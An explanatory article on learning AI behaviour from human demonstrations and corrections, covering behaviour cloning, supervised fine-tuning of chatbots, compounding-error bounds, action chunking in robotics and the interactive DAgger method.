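# Learning AI behaviour from human demonstrations and corrections: the limits of imitation and supervised fine-tuning

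## Demonstrations, corrections and supervised fine-tuning: the basic ideas

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a behaviour from examples of someone else performing it. The examples might show a person driving a car, guiding a robot arm or writing an answer to a question. Each one pairs a situation with what the person did in it, and training adjusts the system until it tends to do the same. Engineers have used this approach for road vehicles since around 1990, and *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) still lists demonstrations, along with simulation and feedback from real runs, among the sources from which robots learn physical behaviour. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the most common form of imitation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

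Imitation is appealing for practical reasons. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that showing a robot how to grasp an object is simple, while designing a numerical reward that produces good grasping can be hard. Imitation also avoids a long period of trial and error, and training tends to be more stable.

### A van and a chatbot

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a coarse camera image and laser range readings and put out a steering direction. At this stage its training examples came from a program, not a human driver. The program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes and paired each with the direction that would bring the van to the centre of the road. After training, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at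 half a metre per second.

Three years later, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau took the examples from a human driver. The person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the live camera image, with the driver's current steering direction as the right answer. After about five minutes of training, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road that the training drive had not covered.

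But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contained no examples of getting back there after a drift. Pomerleau therefore shifted each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering direction to match. Each real image yielded 14 more in which the van appeared out of place. The underlying problem is now called compounding error: a small mistake leads to situations the examples do not cover, where further mistakes follow.

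The chatbot counterpart is InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. The resulting model is good at continuing text, which is different from answering questions. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example using GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the pretrained version might continue with "(2 points)", as if the question were from an exam paper.

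Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write the kind of answers a good assistant would give. These answers covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the answers prepared it for the later stages of training. The fine-tuned model wrote most of the answers that contractors later ranked. It was also the starting point for a second model, which learned from those rankings to score answers, and for reinforcement learning against the scores. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the whole procedure as a way of unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

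### States, actions and policies

The van and the chatbot have little in common as machines, but one vocabulary, which comes from the theory of sequential decisions, fits both.

| Term | Meaning | Van | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The situation in which the system acts | The current camera image | The prompt plus the text written so far |
| Action | A single choice | One of 30 steering directions | The next token (a word or piece of a word) |
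| Policy | A rule giving the probability of each action in each state | From an image to probabilities over directions | From a text to probabilities over tokens |
| Trajectory | One complete run of states and actions | One drive | One written answer |
| Horizon, H | The number of steps in a trajectory | About 2,250 for half a mile | About 400 for a 300-word answer |

The van's horizon is 2,250 steps, because it processes 25 images per second and takes 90 seconds to drive half a mile at full speed. Demonstrators also have policies, which usually involve some chance, so two careful contractors given the same prompt will write different answers.

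When the chatbot picks a token, the next state is the old text with that token added at the end. The van's next camera image depends on the road surface, the tyres and other traffic as well as on how the van steers.

### Behaviour cloning and its objective

The simplest imitation method is behaviour cloning. It treats the demonstrator's actions as labels and trains the policy to predict them from the states, much as one would train a classifier to name the animal in a photograph. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that this is an offline problem, in which the learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot gather new data by acting.

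Write π(a | s) for the probability that a policy π gives to action a in state s. Behaviour cloning chooses the policy that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (over demonstrations) Σ (over steps h = 1 to H) of −log π(a_h | s_h)

Here s_h is the state at step h and a_h is the action the demonstrator took in that state. Each term is a log loss. With natural logarithms, it is zero when the policy gives the demonstrated action probability 1, about 0.69 at probability 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Foster and colleagues also describe a cruder version that counts the steps at which learner and demonstrator disagree. Counting works if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. If the demonstrator's actions vary, counting pushes the learner to always choose the most frequent one, whereas the log loss pushes it to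 match how often the demonstrator takes each action.

The sum does not measure whether an action was good. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents behaviour cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally. Foster and colleagues drop that assumption and ask only how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator. Their reading fits the formula better, because the procedure runs the same way on a reckless driver's records and produces a reckless policy.

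### Supervised fine-tuning as cloning over tokens

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the prompt is the initial state, each token of the answer is an action, and the text so far is the state in which the model chooses the next token. The objective above therefore applies unchanged. Because a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the summed log loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the complete answer, as written out in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026).

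Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the contractor's answer is "It is Canberra", which for simplicity counts as three tokens. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| State | Demonstrated token | Model's probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | It | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Prompt + "It" | is | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Prompt + "It is" | Canberra | 0.25 | 1.39 |
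| Whole answer | | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 2.30 |

Suppose also that in the third state the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the formula for how each training step pushes the tokens' scores. The demonstrated token's score rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability. So "Canberra" gets an upward push of 0.75, "Sydney" gets a downward push of 0.6, and the remaining words share a downward push of 0.15. Once "Canberra" reaches a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer has doubled to 0.2 and the loss has fallen to 1.61.

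The loss is calculated the same way for wording and for facts. In the table, "It" adds three times as much to the loss as "is", although an answer that opened with "The capital" would have been just as good. The context in the second and third rows comes from the contractor's text. If the model were writing the answer itself, it would open with a different word half the time, and this example doesn't show how to continue from there.

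### KL divergence and its two directions

When demonstrators vary, no policy can predict them perfectly, so the average log loss has a floor above zero. The amount by which a learner exceeds the floor is the KL divergence between demonstrator and learner. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ (over actions a) of P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which of the two comes first. Suppose both branches of a fork in the road lead home, and the demonstrators go left half the time while the learner goes left 99% of the time. Then KL(demonstrator‖learner) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01), about 1.6. In the other order, KL(learner‖demonstrator) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5), about 0.6. The learner's average log loss is 2.3, of which 1.6 is KL(demonstrator‖learner)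 and 0.7 is unavoidable because the demonstrators' choices are as unpredictable as a fair coin. If the learner never went right, KL(demonstrator‖learner) would be infinite and KL(learner‖demonstrator) only 0.7.

If the demonstrators instead go left 99% of the time, because the bridge on the right is unsafe, and the learner picks either branch with equal probability, the two values swap: KL(demonstrator‖learner) is 0.6 and KL(learner‖demonstrator) is 1.6. Behaviour cloning minimises KL(demonstrator‖learner), so it penalises a learner heavily for leaving out anything the demonstrators did, but is comparatively lenient towards one that sometimes does what they almost never did. Minimising KL(learner‖demonstrator) may let the learner settle on one of several demonstrated options, but penalises it heavily for adding options the demonstrators almost never took. Forks were a difficulty for ALVINN.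 Pomerleau reported in 1988 that the network could favour two widely different directions at once, and that the steering then often swung between them.

Both orders of the KL divergence are used in practice. If a teacher model exposes its full probabilities, a student model can match them directly, typically by minimising a KL divergence, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) explains. If only sampled answers are available, the student is fine-tuned on those instead. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used KL(learner‖fine-tuned model) as a penalty, computed on the learner's own answers, to keep the learner from drifting into text that the fine-tuned model would rarely write.

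### What people can show, and what they can only judge

A full demonstration is the most demanding kind of guidance to give. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a demonstration usually covers an entire episode and doesn't depend on what the system did, while corrective feedback covers a few steps and refers to something the system did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that turns a flawed trajectory into a better one. The person may push a robot's arm into the right position or name the action it should have taken.

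*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "correction" only for changes made after the run and "intervention" for those made during it, as when a safety driver takes the wheel. Both versions are on record after a correction, but after an intervention one can only estimate how the run would have gone without it. Developers can use the improved version as an ordinary demonstration or as evidence that it is better than the original.

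The natural way to correct a language model is to rewrite its answer. An editor repairs the model's draft, and the repaired text becomes a fine-tuning example. The editor can be the model itself. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as CSET describes it, the model criticises and revises its own harmful responses and is then trained on the revisions. Corrections can also target single decisions. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions at which failed attempts tended to go wrong, generated related cases, and added the right action for each to the training examples.

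Preference ratings differ from demonstrations and corrections because the person says which of several outputs is better without showing what a good one would look like. In reward-based training, the system generates its own attempts, and training makes those with higher numerical scores more likely. These approaches can overlap, since some methods use demonstrations to infer a reward. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) observes that even experts cannot offer a correction in every situation, and that a simple verdict can then at least help to discard bad data.

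### Who writes the demonstrations now

In much current work, a model writes the demonstrations instead of contractors like the 40 used in 2022. People still choose the tasks, set the standards and decide which demonstrations to discard. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes combining prompts by people with synthetic instructions from stronger teacher models. For *Fisher-R1* (2026), a project to train language models to carry out statistical tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 4,611 worked analyses, all following a five-step workflow the researchers had specified. Automatic checks then removed any analysis whose conclusion disagreed with the known answer.

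Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company produced its demonstrations. An earlier version of the model generated those for coding and reasoning, which the team filtered for correctness and quality. For conversation, the team took prompts from real users and had a simulated user continue the exchange for up to 32 turns. Human judgment entered mainly through a written hierarchy of principles, with safety at the top, and through regular human checks during training. A few demonstrations, about the model's identity, were partly handwritten.

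Cost is one reason for this shift, but in some cases a person could not write the right demonstration. Reflection wanted its model, Beam, to decline factual questions it could not answer correctly. Those questions differ from model to model, so the team put each question to an earlier version of Beam 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. They took example refusals from questions the model had never answered correctly and had mostly declined, and example answers from questions it had mostly answered correctly and never answered wrongly. The resulting dataset had about two refusals for every answer.

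Safety examples made up 1.62% of the demonstrations and 0.18% of the tokens in the fine-tuning data for the version of Beam that Reflection trained on human values. Reinforcement learning added more safety training afterwards, but during fine-tuning this small share of the text had to teach the model how to respond to any dangerous request it might receive.

### From the examples to everything else

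Behaviour cloning adds up losses only over the states in the demonstrations, so two policies can have identical losses and behave quite differently in a state that the examples leave out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, similarly explains that the model learns to copy the expert's path but not what to do when a situation matches no example. CSET also warns that fine-tuning comes with no guarantees in untested situations.

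Yet systems trained this way often cope with unfamiliar situations. ALVINN drove in varied weather on stretches of road it had not been trained on. The finished InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was English. Failures can be just as hard to predict from the training results. When the artificial roads Pomerleau used for training had gentler bends than the real test road, the network went wrong at the first sharp curve.

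The loss is an imperfect guide to the quality of a model's answers, even on prompts much like those in training. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the demonstrations their model began to predict held-out demonstrations less well, but that further passes, 16 in all, produced answers that people preferred. A good match to the examples may therefore tell us even less about how a model will behave on unfamiliar prompts.

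## How small copying errors grow over a long task

An imitator that has seen too few demonstrations can pick wrong actions even in situations the demonstrator visited, and more demonstrations fix this. Compounding error is a separate problem, caused by what happens after those wrong actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) describe the learner's error when it acts by itself as larger than its error on the demonstrator's states, typically by a factor that depends on the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

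Suppose a network that drives a van steers wrongly on one in a thousand recorded road images. If the van recovers after each mistake, about one step in a thousand will also go wrong on the road. If a mistake instead leaves the van in a ditch, every remaining step of the drive goes wrong too, so the total error is far greater even though the network's score on the recordings is the same.

### A mistake at any step can spoil the rest

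Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how large the multiplier can get in 2010. Let ε be the learner's average probability, over the states the demonstrator passes through, of choosing a different action from the demonstrator. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over H steps

cost of learner ≤ cost of demonstrator + H²ε

The result is usually called the T²ε bound because Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) use T for the horizon in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

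One factor of H arises because the learner has H chances to make its first mistake, so the probability that it makes one is at most Hε. The other arises because the learner, once off the demonstrated path, may go wrong at every remaining step, and there are up to H of those. For ALVINN's half mile of 2,250 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of wrong steps is Hε, or about 0.2, if mistakes have no after-effects. If they do, the upper limit is H²ε, or about 506 steps, which is more than a fifth of the drive.

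No smaller bound holds for every task. In the worst case, the learner's errors on the demonstrations all occur at the first step. It makes a mistake there with probability Hε, and then performs as badly as possible at every step to the end. Its error rate averaged over all H steps of the demonstrations is still only ε.

Kääriäinen gave a milder example in 2006. A learner predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, each from the symbol before. In training it always sees the correct previous symbol and errs with probability ε. In use it sees its own previous output. According to Ross and colleagues, the expected number of mistakes over H symbols can then reach

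H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

The formula fits a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. If the learner slips once and writes 0 after 0, applying the rule correctly from then on gives the wrong symbol every time, until a second slip puts it back in step. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the formula gives 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 29 mistakes. If errors did not carry over, the expected number would be 1.

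| Position in the sequence | Chance of a wrong symbol, given the correct previous one | Chance of a wrong symbol, given the learner's own previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 1% |
| 10th | 1% | 9% |
| 50th | 1% | 32% |
| 100th | 1% | 43% |

The learner is expected to make only about 0.5 mistakes in a sequence of ten symbols, but about 55 times as many in a sequence of 100. Mistakes accumulate more slowly later on, because the learner's accuracy approaches the 50% expected by chance.

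Quadratic growth in errors became a standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. It also motivated interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels states the learner has reached. With these methods, the growth can fall to linear if mistakes are easy to undo.

### Scoring whole trajectories

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning with the log loss can do much better than the old bound suggests. For a demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state, and with n demonstrations, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

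demonstrator's reward − learner's reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the most reward a whole trajectory can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Neural networks have infinitely many settings, so for them a measure of effective size replaces the count. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. If R is 1 and the logarithm is 20, then 16,000 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, however many steps the task takes.

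The older analysis starts from the average error per step, and that average leaves out something important. An error rate of 1% over runs of 100 steps could mean that one run in a hundred goes wrong from beginning to end. It could also mean that every run contains exactly one mistake. In the first case 99% of runs are perfect, while in the second every run may be ruined. The T²ε bound has to allow for the second case. Foster and colleagues instead work with the probability that learner and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a trajectory, and their argument has three steps:

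1. If the two never disagree during a run, the learner earns what the demonstrator would have earned. If they do disagree, it loses at most R. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the probability of any disagreement.
2. That probability is the same whichever of them is driving. Up to the first disagreement both would have produced the same run, so a test on the demonstrator's trajectories already catches every run in which the learner would have gone astray by itself.
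3. The log loss keeps this probability small. Since the summed loss reflects the probability of a whole trajectory, minimising it selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit the probability of disagreement to roughly log|Π|/n, with each trajectory counting as one example however long it is.

A learner that counts mistakes gets a similar guarantee if it fits the demonstrations perfectly. But if training stops slightly short of the best fit, the leftover error can harm performance up to H times as much as it would under the log loss, where the harm doesn't depend on the horizon H.

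The theorem depends on three assumptions. The demonstrator must be realizable, meaning that the learner can represent its policy exactly; otherwise the effect of the mismatch may again grow with H. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because otherwise it could have H separate policies to learn. And the total reward must have a fixed ceiling, such as one point for a correct final answer. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound again depends on H.

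The last assumption is that the demonstrator doesn't vary, but people usually do. Two runs by the same person differ somewhere, so the probability of any disagreement is no longer a useful measure, and the proof needs a different method. The gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The size of this penalty depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. If two choices lead to equally good results, varying between them does little harm.

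This is how the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows with the horizon in each case:

| Demonstrator and learner | Fixed ceiling on total reward | Up to one point per step |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent demonstrator, shared parameters | No growth | H |
| Consistent demonstrator, separate policy for each step | H | H² |
| Varying demonstrator, shared parameters | No growth | H² at worst |

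Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks they could lengthen. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and BeamRider is an Atari shooting game. In both, a trained network supplied the demonstrations. The imitator had the same architecture but started from fresh weights, so it could in principle match the demonstrator exactly. They also scaled the rewards so that longer runs could not earn more. As the task length grew from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because a longer recording contains more examples.

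The results for text were less clear-cut. A small GPT-2 model learned to complete strings of brackets by closing every open one in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, it fell further short of the demonstrator as the completions got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, and they found that the size of the demonstrator's weights increased with length. Their explanation is consistent with the theorem, which represents the complexity of the policy class as |Π|, but anyone using such a model would still get worse results on longer tasks.

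The same distinction matters in a dispute about language models. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that growing errors are a basic limitation of predicting one token at a time. Foster and colleagues think the problem in practice more likely comes from the difficulty of learning the right distribution over texts. If the reward is one point for a right answer, the length of the text affects their guarantee only through its effect on that difficulty.

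### When actions are continuous

The argument about whole trajectories holds only if the learner usually matches the demonstrator exactly. This is possible when the actions are tokens or button presses, but a steering angle or motor command can take any value in a range, and a learner that is off by a thousandth of a degree still doesn't match. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple case in which the learner's average error falls as 1/n while its probability of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can then grow.

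When actions are continuous, the effect of copying errors depends on how the physical system responds to small deviations. Engineers call a system stable if the effect of a nudge dies away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability, in which the effect is at most a fixed multiple of the nudge, and this limit shrinks by a constant factor each step. With a factor of 0.9, the limit falls to about a third of its starting value after 10 steps and half a percent after 50. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation is not always safe even in such a system.

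Copying errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable, both on its own and under the demonstrator's control, and the demonstrator's policy is smooth and always gives the same action in the same state. In a family of tasks constructed to meet these conditions, there is at least one on which the learner's error when it acts on its own is at least about 1.05^H times the error achievable on the demonstrator's states, where H is the number of steps. This holds until the error reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. A deviation growing at 5% per step would go from one millimetre to 13 centimetres in 100 steps, and to 17 metres in 200.

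This result covers every procedure that learns only from the recorded demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. However, it applies only if the learned policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds the same kind of randomness in every state. A second theorem removes these restrictions on the policy if the system may be unstable when left alone. In the worst case, errors then grow exponentially under any policy learned from such demonstrations.

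The proof for stable systems uses two possible worlds with different physics and different demonstrators. Each demonstrator's corrections keep their own world stable but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations don't give the learner enough information to determine which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe, since both worlds are stable, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. Any simple policy that imitates well enough will make one of the worlds unstable, and small deviations there will keep growing. A learner that knew the physics could avoid this by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

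In a simulation of such a system, an ordinary cloned policy drifted further and further off course. Sending no commands produced larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and in the end this approach did better than every learned policy.

These are worst cases, and not every continuous task behaves like them. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but the imitators there did not get worse as the task got longer. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the problem when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the demonstrator's usual path. Without such data, changing the form of the policy can still avoid the problem in stable systems. The two options are action chunking and a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise and can vary its randomness from state to state.

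### Why committing to several actions helps

With action chunking, the policy predicts a series of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives another. Robot models that work this way include SmolVLA, GR00T and the π series (*Don't Throw Away the Tail*, 2026). Chunking can raise success rates substantially. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The success rate was 68.9% with single actions and 89.2% with chunks. This is surprising at first sight, because a robot that carries out ten actions at 20 per second goes half a second without using new camera images.

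Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They prove that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable when left alone. A flawed policy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying its own deviations, but during a chunk it cannot react, so the deviation fades. The researchers consider this stability assumption realistic for many robot arms, because the policy often sends only target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them. For systems that are not stable by themselves, they recommend adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include recoveries. Pomerleau's shifted road images served much the same purpose.

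Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether deviations fade in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the following actions unchanged and tracked the deviation over 24 steps. In every task, the deviation clearly shrank, at a rate that would at least halve it over that period, for at most 5.5% of starting states. It clearly grew for between 3% and 31% of starting states, depending on the task, and did neither for the rest. Most of the growth came early. Over the first eight steps alone, the deviation grew for between 40% and 85% of starting states, then tended to level off. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step seldom made a growing error shrink.

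That counts against steady fading as the general reason chunks work. The levelling off could still favour long chunks, since a short one may end while the error is rising fastest. But Goyal introduced one error at a time and did not measure how chunk length affected success, so the experiment does not show whether it does.

Two other possible explanations are that chunks reduce the number of decisions, and so the effective horizon, or that they keep movements consistent from one step to the next. Lazzati and colleagues tested both with a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. This policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary single-step policy and never commits to a sequence of actions, so it should do poorly if either explanation accounts for the gain from chunks.

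| Success rate, % | Single action | Chunk | Delayed action | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic, Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic, Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy beat the chunked one. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that an older observation looks more like the demonstrations because it was recorded when the robot had drifted less. Under their smoothness assumptions, a single-step policy's error can grow by a factor of about 2^H over H steps in the worst case. For chunks or delays of k steps, the bound grows as (k+1)^(H/k). With H = 100 and k = 10, the bound falls from about 10^30 to about 2.6 × 10^10. Errors on a real robot would not reach either value. In this analysis, the delay accounts for the whole improvement.

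Delays also help a policy copy people's timing. In one Libero task, the person controlling the robot pauses at a drawer handle before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy can tell how long it has been waiting from an image several steps old, but not from the current image alone. Timing is only part of why chunking helps, though, because chunking also gave large gains on some tasks where the current image predicted the person's actions about equally well.

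On Robomimic, another set of simulated tasks, the plain delayed policy did worse than chunking, most clearly in Tool Hang, which requires a precise insertion. Lazzati and colleagues then varied the delay at random from step to step, using a network trained on chunks, and recovered most of the difference. They conclude that such a network learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations, and that using all of these predictions gives some of the benefit of combining several models. On a real Franka robot arm, with three tasks and 50 demonstrations of each, random delays did as well as chunking or better. But at 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies fell short, and treating groups of five actions as units improved them considerably. People adjust their movements much less often than 50 times a second, so neighbouring actions in a recording are part of the same movement.

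Chunks may also make up for a policy's lack of memory, an explanation that Goyal attributes to Zeng and others (2026). *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) reports supporting evidence from five tasks on a real two-armed robot. When the policy was given only the current frame, cutting the chunk from 32 steps to 8 made the robot shaky and performance collapsed, but the 8-step chunk did best when the policy was given the last 32 steps. By contrast, Lazzati and colleagues say that policies given a history usually perform very poorly because there are many possible histories and few demonstrations. The findings may differ because of the training data or network design, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

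Longer chunks can also change what a policy with memory learns. In *BPP* (2026), policies trained on long chunks and those trained on short ones both learned features that tracked the history well on the demonstrator's runs. On the policies' own runs, the error in those features rose 2.9-fold with long chunks and 7.2-fold with short ones. Training on chunks of 50 actions but carrying out only 10 still worked much better than training on chunks of 10, so part of the benefit comes from the harder prediction task rather than from committing to more actions at a time.

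The experiments make it unlikely that the gain from chunking has a single cause. The delay test gives the strongest evidence, because most of the gain remains when the test removes commitment, at least at moderate control speeds.

### Text, software and robot arms

A model that writes text comes closest to the favourable case. Its actions are tokens, it uses the same parameters at every step, and many tasks have one overall score. Each action also has a simple effect, which is to add a token to the text. But demonstrators vary, and the model may not be able to represent their behaviour exactly. Longer texts also tend to require more complex behaviour, as in the brackets example.

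A software agent, such as a model that edits code and runs commands, also acts through tokens and is often judged only once, at the end. The theorem of Foster and colleagues holds however the agent's environment responds, so in principle it covers a changing file system. But a project of several hundred steps tends to involve decisions that don't come up in a short one, so the policy the agent must learn probably becomes more complex with length. An early mistake, such as deleting the wrong file, can also ruin all the work that follows. If the agent cannot match its demonstrator closely, something like the older H²ε bound is the more realistic guide to how badly it can perform.

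A robot arm is a continuous system. When it moves freely under position control, it is closest to the stable case, where action chunks and more flexible policies can help. Contact and tight tolerances make errors grow faster. Among the four Robomimic tasks in Goyal's study, errors typically grew fastest in demonstrations of Tool Hang. When small deviations keep growing unless corrected, the demonstrations have to include the corrections.

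## Corrections given while the system acts

More recordings of good driving mostly repeat the same situations. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller on recordings of a human player steering round a track in the racing game Super Tux Kart. Training on more laps did not make the controller fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from its mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings did not show what to do when right up against one. The trained controller sometimes stopped in that position and got stuck.

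The missing examples would show what the demonstrator would do in states the learner has reached. More demonstrations won't supply them if the demonstrator never gets into those states. Staging them in advance is also difficult because the learner's mistakes depend on what it has learned so far. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the failures robot operators act out may not resemble the ones a trained policy runs into. Pomerleau's shifted road images worked because a van in a lane mostly goes wrong by drifting sideways, whereas a robot handling a shirt can go wrong in many more ways.

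### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples in rounds:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The current policy runs, and the system records every state it visits.
3. The demonstrator says what they would do in each of those states.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data.
5. The learner trains again on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2. After the last round, the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

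In the simplest version, the answers in step 3 don't affect the run. The learner keeps driving, even towards a ditch, while the demonstrator notes what it should be doing. Developers can also let the demonstrator choose some of the actions, and reduce that share each round. This keeps the early policies from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never encounter. Keeping the old data also matters, because a policy trained only on the latest round could repeat its earlier mistakes.

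With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

cost of learner ≤ cost of demonstrator + uHε + a constant

Ross and colleagues write this as uTε. The error rate ε is now the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner could achieve on the states that the learner's own policies visited across all the rounds.

The quantity u measures how well the demonstrator can recover from a mistake. Suppose the learner takes one action in a state it has reached, and the demonstrator then finishes the run. The most this action can add to the cost, compared with the demonstrator taking over immediately, is u.

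The bound uHε comes from comparing a series of runs in which the learner hands over to the demonstrator one step later each time. In the first run, the demonstrator takes every step. In the second, the learner takes the first step and the demonstrator takes the rest, and so on until the learner takes every step. Each additional step by the learner can raise the expected cost only if the learner disagrees with the demonstrator there, and then by at most u. The probability of disagreement averages ε over the H steps, so the total increase is at most uHε.

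For ALVINN's half mile of 2,250 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the main term depends on u as follows:

| After one wrong steering action | u | uHε, in bad steps |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator recovers at once | 1 | 0.2 |
| The demonstrator needs two seconds to steer back | 50 | 11 |
| The van is in a ditch for the rest of the drive | up to 2,250 | 506 |

The last figure equals the T²ε bound for plain behaviour cloning, so DAgger has no theoretical advantage in that case. In the other two cases, the comparison is fair only if ε is the same for both methods. DAgger's ε may be higher because one policy has to handle a wider range of situations.

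The theory also calls for a great many rounds, roughly in proportion to u times H, even with unlimited data in each round. In their experiments, Ross and colleagues got large gains with 20 rounds.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), Ross and Bagnell use a cliff road to show that irreversible actions can weaken DAgger's guarantee and also make a worse policy score better. DAgger counts every disagreement with the demonstrator equally. Once the car has gone over the cliff, it can't be steered back, so the demonstrator holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore disagree with the demonstrator less often than one that stays on the road and makes small steering errors.

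Ross and Bagnell's remedy, AggreVaTe, also records the consequences of actions. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries an action, then the demonstrator finishes the run. The training signal for that action is a score for how badly the rest of the run goes. Someone has to assign that score, although Ross and Bagnell think even a crude estimate can help.

AggreVaTe can still fail if the demonstrator is much more skilled than the learner can become. Suppose a short road runs along a narrow ridge and a longer road is safe. A skilled demonstrator finishes sooner on the ridge road, so AggreVaTe trains the learner to take it. But if no policy available to the learner can stay on the ridge, the learner will fall off, even though it could have managed the longer road.

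### Results in two games

In Super Tux Kart, each round of DAgger added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 labelled images. The controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. SMILe, an earlier interactive method, picks at random among the policies from its rounds. Its controller still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

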